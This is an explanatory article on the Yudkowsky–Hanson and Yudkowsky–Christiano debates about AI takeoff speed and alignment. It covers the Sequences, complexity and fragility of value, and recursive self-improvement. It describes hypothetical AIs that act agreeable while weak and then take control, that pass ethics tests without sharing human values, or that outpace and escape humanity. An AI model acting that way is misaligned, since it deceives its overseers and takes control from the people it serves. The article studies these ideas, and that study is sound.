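# The Sequences and the Yudkowsky–Hanson and Yudkowsky–Christiano debates on AI alignment and takeoff

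## Who took part in these debates, and when?

Between 2006 and 2022 three American writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, argued in public about what would happen once computers could do most human mental work. They argued mainly on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, but also in one debate on stage and some long chat-room conversations. Much of the dispute was about takeoff, the period in which AI advances from roughly human ability, or from a modest effect on the economy, to far beyond that level. The rest was about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky expected one project to race ahead of everyone else, which would probably be fatal for humanity. Hanson expected the whole world economy to speed up together. Christiano expected fast but continuous progress, and thought researchers might be able to align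 AI built with ordinary machine learning.

Thousands of blog readers followed the 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), one of those readers, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, compared the exchange's standing among transhumanists (people who hope technology will transform the human condition) to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

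The debates grew out of an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, published in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

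Later writers use "superintelligence" for what Good called "ultraintelligence", meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. They call the loop he described "recursive self-improvement", and his proviso that the machine be docile has developed into the problem of alignment. In that passage, Good did not say how long the explosion would take or whether it would happen in one laboratory or everywhere at once, and Yudkowsky and Hanson debated both questions.

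### The three writers

Hanson is an economist who began in physics. His faculty biography, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. That work included artificial intelligence, according to Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson*. He then earned a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and joined George Mason University's economics faculty in 1999. By 2008, when the debate opened, he had also spent years designing prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was then an associate professor with a busy blog and a long-standing interest in economic growth over very long periods.

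Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree; he did not attend high school. In the late 1990s and early 2000s he was a prominent participant in the Extropians mailing list, which Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but by 2008 he had come to think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe. He was then a research fellow at the institute and was writing a blog post nearly every day.

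Christiano joined the debates later. In the summer of 2008, a few months before Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate, he was a schoolboy and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and took a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). He was still a doctoral student in 2016, when his blog posts on how to align machine-learning systems brought him into dispute with Yudkowsky. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. He therefore came to the argument as a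 practitioner of machine learning, unlike Yudkowsky and Hanson.

### The Sequences

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and, according to the EA Forum, moved his old posts there as the site's first content. Many of them belonged to "sequences", series of posts on one theme meant to be read in order, and readers came to call the whole collection the Sequences. It consists of several hundred essays from 2006 to 2009 on reasoning, minds, values and AI. In the later book *Rationality*, Yudkowsky describes the book's contents as two years of daily blog posts and admits he did a large number of things wrong in them.

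That book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in March 2015. MIRI's *Rationality* (2015), the release announcement, describes around 340 posts in six volumes, collected in a single ebook. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the introductions, gave the exact count on LessWrong in *Rationality* (Bensinger, 2015): 333 essays from the two blogs and five older ones from Yudkowsky's personal site, arranged in 26 sequences lettered A to Z. They run to about 600,000 words. Bensinger included 58 posts that had never belonged to a named sequence, and put everything in a fixed order because people had complained that the old archive had none.

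Most of the book is about how to reason. The essays most relevant to the AI debates are in the third volume, on minds and goals, and the fifth, on human values. Yudkowsky wrote his side of the 2008 debate during this run of daily posts, and he often linked to earlier essays as if Hanson had read them all.

### The exchanges from 2008 to 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | Hanson posts "Outside View of the Singularity" on Overcoming Bias |
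| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the same blog, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller |
| June 2011 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at Jane Street Capital |
| 2013 | MIRI publishes the debate as an ebook |
| 2014 | Hanson posts "I Still Don't Get Foom" |
| 2016 | Christiano sets out the case for aligning AI built with known methods |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree over the Go program AlphaGo Zero |
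| 2018 | Christiano publishes "Takeoff Speeds"; Yudkowsky publishes a critique of Christiano's alignment proposal |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky and Christiano talk directly, and MIRI publishes the logs |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"; Christiano replies within the month |

The blog debate began on 12 November 2008, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to improve its own tools in secret until it could "take over the world". The table of contents of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) lists 55 posts in the debate proper: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky, two by Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and one by Miller, an economist. "Foom" is the debaters' word for a takeoff so fast that one AI system outpaces everyone else. The ebook also contains a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by the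 writer Kaj Sotala, and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a long technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to make the case more carefully.

The trading firm Jane Street hosted the 2011 debate. In a sponsor's note beside Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), it advertised a new panel on the intelligence explosion, with four other speakers, for October 2026.

After the ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly returned to the subject when an event prompted them. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson's 2014 post responded to *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in a pair of 2017 posts the two men disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero had shown.

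Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano began as an exchange of long essays, months or years apart, which they wrote partly for each other and partly for a growing field of researchers. In late 2021 the two met in a chat room. Alexander reports that they spent most of those hours trying to work out exactly where they disagreed, and agreed that the honest course was to write down predictions for the next few years. This was hard because both expected much the same world until shortly before the end. They took another three months to agree on a bet about how soon an AI would win at the Mathematical Olympiad. In June 2022 their essays turned from takeoff to alignment. Yudkowsky listed more than forty reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano set out where he agreed and disagreed.

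### Some working vocabulary

All three writers measure growth by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If world output grows by a fraction *r* each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*). Alexander puts the current doubling time of the world economy at about 25 years, which corresponds to growth of 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent.

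An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. To make one, engineers would need a scan of the brain's cells and their connections, a model of how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and a computer large enough to run the simulation. They would not need a theory of intelligence, just as someone can copy a recording without knowing any music. Hanson has long considered emulation a likely way to reach human-level AI, and he wrote a book about the society that would result, *The Age of Em* (2016).

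The terms inside view and outside view come from psychology. The inside view means forecasting from how the thing itself works, and the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar past cases. Daniel Kahneman used to tell a story about a team he was on that was writing a school textbook. The members took the inside view and guessed that they needed about two more years. One of them then recalled that around 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight. Hanson announced his method by putting "Outside View" in the title of his June 2008 post, and Yudkowsky did the same that November by calling his opening contribution "The Weak Inside View".

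### How fast, how local, how hard to align

Readers of these debates often confuse three questions: how fast takeoff will be, whether it will happen inside one project or across the whole economy, and how hard alignment is. The debaters also had trouble separating them in the first week. On 16 November 2008, Hanson posted a list of factors that decide how far one competitor pulls ahead of the others, and called it "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the title should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff". By an unfriendly AI he meant one with bad final values, so a single mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if its values were good. Hanson apologized and reworded a sentence.

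How fast a takeoff happens is also a separate question from how local it is. Alexander sums up Hanson's expectation as "gradual", like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The word fits the way Hanson expected change to spread, through many inventors and firms, but it is misleading about the pace. In an article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008, Hanson estimated that, if past transitions were a guide, the world economy might come to double every week to every month. Christiano's term "slow takeoff" also misleads about pace. It means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so even the slow scenario includes a world economy growing at 19 percent a year.

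| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast? | Hours to a few years from human-like AI to superintelligence | A new era of growth, with output perhaps doubling every week to every month | Probably continuous: a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling |
| How local? | One project or system | The whole economy | Many companies and governments |
| How hard to align? | Beyond present methods | A lesser worry unless one competitor comes to dominate | Hard, but perhaps possible with known machine-learning methods |

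The table gives each man's main expectation but not his doubts. Christiano, for example, told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky's position on alignment has, if anything, hardened. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed by the LessWrong user gustaf (*Transcript*, 2026), he told the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving that aligning a superintelligence was more or less out of reach for current human institutions. Christiano has become more alarmed, mostly about timing. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and said that people would quite likely lose control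 of the systems at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion.

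## What did the Sequences say about minds and values?

Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligence would probably be fatal rests on claims he argued for in essays between late 2007 and early 2009. He held that intelligence is the ability to hit a target, and that it hardly limits what the target is. He also held that the targets people would want hit are rare and very hard to describe. Fifteen years later, his critics could check that last claim against language models.

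### Intelligence as aim

Yudkowsky wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to a chess program or natural selection as readily as to a person. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed one that depends only on the outcome an agent brings about, not on how the agent thinks. It ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then takes the fraction *p* that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. This fraction is the chance that an outcome picked at random would have been at least as good for the agent. Optimization power, in bits, is log₂(1/*p*).

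Suppose an agent wants all ten switches on a panel to be on. Only one of the 1,024 possible settings is that good, so reaching it shows log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of optimization power. If the agent gets only nine switches on, 11 settings are at least as good as the result, and the score drops to about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. Hitting a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits, and one in a trillion about 40.

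Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could do this sum for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for judging rougher methods. The sum needs a ranking of outcomes and an estimate of how likely each would be with no agent around, and both are open to dispute. If someone flips a coin 30 times, you could always claim that a mind wanted exactly the resulting sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. His remedy was to assume a mind only when describing its goals and power shortens the whole account of events. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be explained without desires.

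One commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so a burglar who tries every combination on a lock scores as high as one who works it out. Another pointed out that a 10-bit result can be evidence that no optimizer was at work, if every optimizer under consideration would have achieved 100 bits. Yudkowsky's fuller definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", partly addresses the first objection, because it also takes into account the resources an agent uses and the range of tasks it can handle.

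The formula's important feature for alignment is that it accepts any ranking of outcomes. An agent that wants every switch off earns the same 10 bits. On this picture, an AI that grew more powerful through recursive self-improvement would get better at hitting its target, but the process wouldn't improve the target itself. This follows from how Yudkowsky defined his terms, so it doesn't show whether the capable minds people actually build will have bad targets.

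### The space of possible minds

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984. Yudkowsky maps this space as a sphere in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). All of humanity occupies a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in design. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that might be far smarter than us but that we would still recognize as people, and around that is a larger region for whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains every other possible mind. Natural selection lies outside the sphere, among processes that optimize but aren't minds.

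Yudkowsky considered it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, because the word covers nearly the whole space of possible minds. Two AI designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He argued that even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, the claim "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true.

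People usually predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are roughly alike. LessWrong's *Mind design space* lists traits you can safely assume in a complete stranger, such as feeling anger and happiness, seeing and hearing, and speaking a language. Those traits come from the particular history of our ancestors. Yudkowsky used old pulp magazine covers to illustrate the mistake of assuming that other minds share them. On these covers, a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider why a giant insect would. Yudkowsky thought people make the same mistake about AI when they imagine a machine doing something monstrous, think of the reasons they wouldn't do it, and conclude that the machine would notice those reasons too. The machine would notice them only if its design included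 something that looked for them.

The trillion-bit count undermines any guarantee that all minds are kind. It doesn't give a probability that the AI somebody builds will be unkind, because engineers don't draw designs at random from the space of possible minds. They choose an architecture and training data, and for language models the data are mostly human writing. It is hard to say where such a model belongs on Yudkowsky's map, because its output resembles a person's but its inner workings may not.

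### The outcome pump, the smiling faces and the fragile future

If intelligence doesn't supply good goals, the builders have to, and Yudkowsky thought almost everyone underestimated how hard that would be. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from November 2007, makes the case with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and doesn't understand English. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the pump resets 99 percent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 percent of the time when it lands tails, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

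Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. You give the pump a photograph of her and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has an emergency regret button and is set up to avoid almost any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it. That future scores very well because she is far from the building and the button was never pressed. If you forbid explosions, she might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each patch rules out one bad outcome but none of the others you haven't thought of. A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, which is why "get my mother out" sounds like a safe thing to ask.

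You also want her unburned and not traumatized, and you would accept the death of the family dog to save her but not that of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He didn't think morality was infinitely complicated. Some finite description would cover every judgment you would make, but he expected the shortest one to be long. (Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that produces something its Kolmogorov complexity, and Yudkowsky means "complex" in that sense.)

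An obvious answer is to let the machine learn what people want from examples. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed something like this in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. He said Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. He added that any superintelligence would be better than people at telling a face from a picture of one.

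Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (August 2008) with an argument about learning. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images. A concept like "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to do that. Any realistic set of labelled photographs fits an enormous number of those concepts, including some that count molecular smiley faces as smiles and some that don't. Which one the machine learns depends on the built-in biases of its learning method. He retold a story, which he had never been able to trace to its source, about an army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted 100 test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days.

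Yudkowsky then supposed that the AI does learn exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it takes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and makes copies. Hibbard has turned out to be right on the narrower question of recognition, since ordinary AI models today can tell a smiling child from a smiley-shaped molecule. But better recognition wouldn't stop the AI from copying faces. Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 so that human expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness, which looks a little like the human-feedback training that Christiano later helped develop. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes.

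In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky concluded that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He described minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom would find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery or friendship, but doesn't care whether the feeling is true, would live in a permanent daydream. A mind that values everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was possible. He later compared the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted.

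Some readers thought this narrow-minded, since a galaxy full of strange creatures pursuing strange ends might be fine. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be, and said such a galaxy would count as success. But valuing variety and strangeness is itself human, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to produce either.

### What would make the claim false?

The most systematic statement of these ideas is *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for. It breaks the claim into premises. The right-hand column gives the finding that would refute each one.

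| Premise | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | A mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal | Very intelligent minds arrive at decent goals whatever they start with |
| Intrinsic complexity | What people value consists of many independent facts | One simple rule generates all of it |
| Incompressibility | No short instruction to an AI will reliably lead to good results | Somebody finds a short goal that a powerful AI can safely pursue |
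| Fragility | Losing a small part of the specification loses most of the value | A near miss yields nearly all the value |

The support for these premises is uneven. For intrinsic complexity, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, adventure and good reputation. The argument against reducing this list to happiness is that a powerful AI that wanted only happiness would have no need for freedom or friendship, and could produce more happiness with a great many brains set to maximum pleasure. That seems right to me, but it shows only that the obvious reductions fail.

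The case for incompressibility is weaker. It starts from the fact that fewer than one in 1,024 of all 1,000-byte strings can shrink to 990 bytes. But human values came from evolution and culture, not a random draw, and a long list of observations sometimes has a short explanation, as the motions of the planets did.

Fragility is the most open to criticism of the four. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* usefully distinguishes leaving out part of human value from adding something to it. If an AI maximizes the whole of human value plus some unrelated goal, then on fairly mild assumptions about scale, the world it runs is still good. So values are fragile while people are trying to define them, but reasonably robust after that. A commenter added that things nobody aims at can still be produced in quantity, as the modern economy produces plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to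 maximize it. The fragility premise also assumes that the AI pushes its goal to the limit. And it may prove too much, because people's values differ, and if every small difference were ruinous, you couldn't trust the future to your neighbour either. Yudkowsky did say that only some omissions are fatal, but he gave no way to tell in advance which ones.

The four premises concern only goals that a programmer writes down directly, so together they rule out less than readers often suppose. Arbital explicitly exempts indirect methods, such as an AI that learns what people want by studying them. Yudkowsky recommended detailed learning from human values in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), where he called the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so".

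### Arguing without experiments

The essays on evidence and bias taught a way of arguing that readers then applied to AI. Its core is Bayes' rule in odds form. If you give a claim odds of 1 to 4, then see something eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, your odds should become 8 to 4. An observation that is equally likely either way should not change your odds. Yudkowsky told readers to ask what a belief led them to expect, and to distrust arguments they had collected after choosing the conclusion.

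In most sciences a bad theory eventually fails a test, but nobody could test a superintelligence in 2008, so spotting errors of reasoning was nearly the only way to catch bad theories about it. This practice also gave readers of the same essays a common language, and made it normal among them to state a probability and change it in public.

The exchange with Hibbard shows a drawback of the method. Yudkowsky diagnosed two "anthropomorphic errors" in Hibbard's thinking and remarked that nobody has to pass a certification test before talking about AI morality. Even a correct diagnosis of bias doesn't show that the other person's conclusion is wrong. The argument was also hard for outsiders to criticise. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence of the thesis would take readers back through 75 percent of his posts on Overcoming Bias, and that he would assume they knew the arguments.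 Critics who rejected one step had trouble identifying it among those hundreds of posts.

### Do language models count against the essays?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It answered moral questions sensibly and mostly did what its users meant, even when they worded their requests badly. If asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, it wouldn't have suggested causing a gas explosion. That October, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this behavior should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more hopeful.

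*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) is about what Barnett called value identification, which means having an explicit function that anyone can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. This takes more than understanding human values, because a system that understands them might lie or stay silent. Barnett agreed that nobody at MIRI had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, but he said MIRI had called value identification hard. As evidence he cited a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4 gave its ratings openly when asked, and Barnett thought its successors would soon be an adequate function of this kind.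 He left open whether it would be hard to make an AI care about the function's ratings.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always meant the preferences. The complexity of human values matters because it makes that second, less reliable step harder. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for someone building a perpetual motion machine, welcome but no reason for hope. He conceded that he hadn't expected anything like GPT-4. In May 2024 he added a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that it concerns what a superintelligence would have to want, and that people who read it as a claim about what AI can't understand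 were misrepresenting it.

Bensinger asked what GPT-4 had added, since engineers could always have built a machine that consults a human about what is good, and nobody thought that phoning a moral philosopher would solve alignment. Other commenters in Barnett's thread thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the AI that makes the decision and share everything it knows. Another participant made what may be the best technical point in the discussion. An AI with a good model of the world needs only a short extra instruction to pick out "what humans value", but the same is true of any number of wrong goals. Training will find the right goal only if that goal is simpler to pick out than the wrong ones, and a better model of the world makes all of them simpler to pick out.

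Yudkowsky is right about what the old texts say about understanding. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so the story can't be about a machine that misunderstands. MIRI wrote in its technical agenda, published well before GPT-4, that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for don't give up contraception, and that a system smart enough to work out its makers' goals must still somehow be built to pursue them. Barnett's own footnotes include this passage.

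The claim that the problem was *always* making the system care fits the essays less well. The pump does what its settings specify, and the AI that copies smiling faces does care about smiles. In both stories the builders succeed in giving the machine a goal but fail to choose a good one. Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories* that novices think the problem is to coerce an AI into obedience, when the real problem is "one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which he said no set of training examples could fully define. Barnett therefore has good grounds for saying that the essays treated specifying the goal as a large difficulty in its own right, and language models have made a fair part of it easier. They handle everyday cases well, including many that nobody labelled for them. They haven't settled the case that worried Yudkowsky most, in which a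 powerful optimizer searches out situations unlike anything in the training data and the model's judgment must still be sound.

MIRI's later writing emphasizes a different problem from the 2007 story, which depended on a device that granted a wish to the letter. In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues wrote that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. They separated outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system, and called the inner problem "the more fundamental issue". In their view, developers are nowhere near being able to cause a be-careful-what-you-wish-for disaster, because they can't yet give an AI a goal they have chosen.

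Max Harms of MIRI gave the contraception example again in an interview with Wiblin after Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said that people can see what evolution was "trying" to make them do, and they don't care. The example shows that an agent can understand what it was selected to do without caring about it, but not that this has happened in a model whose developers trained it directly to act on what people ask. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) still found Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and "LLM people" on the other, and had objections to both.

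The two camps also have no agreed test for whether a model shares human preferences or only predicts them. A commenter in Barnett's thread asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts them, and what observation would show the difference. The clearest answer came from a reader who would readily accept that an emulated human brain had its own preferences, but thought existing models worked too differently from a brain for the comparison to help.

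## Why did Yudkowsky expect one AI project to outrun the world?

An AI with bad goals endangers everyone only if nobody can stop it, so Yudkowsky's fears also depended on how quickly one system could become stronger than the rest of the world. He gave his reasons in five blog posts over about ten days, starting on 24 November 2008. In the boldest statement of the claim, *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he expected a jump in ability that would take weeks or hours, not years or decades, and would happen in one place. The jump would leave the AI far smarter than anything else. It would then quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. To get started, it might order custom proteins over the internet, with a 72-hour turnaround.

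### Why progress might jump

Yudkowsky first argued that steady effort can produce sudden progress. One way is through a cascade, in which each development makes the next one possible. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he suggested that farming mattered less for the extra people it fed than for the developments it led to. Settled farmers traded regularly, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Food surpluses and cities also let some people spend their whole lives thinking about one subject.

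An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Yudkowsky thought natural selection almost entirely lacked insight, because it only tries small changes to what already exists. He also listed roughness, meaning that the easy and hard stretches of a problem are unevenly spread, and resource overhangs, meaning stocks of something useful that a newcomer can suddenly access.

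In *Recursion, Magic*, he also listed "magic", meaning methods nobody has thought of yet. Victorians asked about the future would have described flying machines and gigantic engines, but not nanotechnology. A mind smarter than ours should surprise us at least as much when it looks for shortcuts. This is a reason to be less certain about any forecast, but the unknowns could include obstacles as well as shortcuts.

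Yudkowsky based most of his argument on cycles and recursion. In a cycle, the output of one round becomes the input of the next. Recursion is the special case in which an AI works to improve its own thinking.

### Fermi's atomic pile

Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the heap of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. A heap that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have two or three after 10,000 generations if *k* is 0.9994, and about 400,000 if *k* is 1.0006.

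Fermi calculated that *k* would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team withdrew the last control rod in steps. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky wrote that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

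The doubling took as long as two minutes only because some neutrons are released late. Yudkowsky explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come from the later decay of fission products, and that without these *k* was only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether growth continues, but the pace also depends on how long each round takes. An AI that rewrites its own code might finish a round quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory would have to wait years.

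For a self-improving AI, *k* is roughly the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Yudkowsky had no model for calculating exactly where the threshold was, as Fermi did. The pile shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show that AI will reach one.

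### Progress that feeds back into the mind that makes it

Some readers replied that humanity has been improving itself for thousands of years, since people use tools to make better tools. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing between levels of improvement. In his account, natural selection built the brain, the brain produced methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people used the knowledge to build bridges. Better science gave people more knowledge and better methods, but it didn't change the design of their brains.

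Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. That is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. It can install the new version and start the next job as a slightly better programmer.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and you spend the interest, you have received $30 after three years. Total returns *y* grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is time. If you reinvest the interest, the rate of growth depends on what you already have:

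d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = *e*^(*mt*) if you start from one unit, with *m* now the rate of interest.

In the first case a mind of fixed ability accumulates results, while in the second the results increase the ability that produces them. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI. But human progress was already roughly exponential with brains that stayed the same, so he expected steeper progress once the brains improved too.

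He also expected many self-improving programs to stall. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can optimize its own code. In *Recursion, Magic*, he supposed that this makes it 20 percent faster and that it uses the time saved to find more improvements. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, and levels off at 25. This is a chain with *k* = 0.2, which has a total gain of 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

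Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, was a more interesting failure. It used rules of thumb to design things, and it had further rules for changing its rules, including the rules for making changes. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat helping to prune the rules. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight.

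Yudkowsky expected programmers to do most of the work at first, until the AI could make improvements large enough to lead to others. The decisive moment would come when it could do AI theory as well as human researchers. His test for this in *Hard Takeoff* was whether the AI could rewrite the field's standard textbook. After that, he thought its progress should "either flatline or blow up". Progress between those extremes would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he called this narrow possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

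### What does an AI get back for its effort?

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the argument into a question for economists. If an AI invests mental work in improving its own mind, how much extra mental work does it get back? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The AI might use its work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and each could have a different return. He described three possible worlds:

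| Return | His name for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Fizzle | Each gain costs far more than the last, and AI isn't worth using for most skilled work |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy |
| *k* well above 1, with short rounds | Explosion | One system improves its code and acquires computers until it far surpasses people |

Yudkowsky attributed the middle view to Hanson and held the last one himself. The fizzle can happen if *w* units of work return only log *w*. A million units then return about 14 (using natural logarithms), and adding those 14 to the next investment raises its return by about one part in a million.

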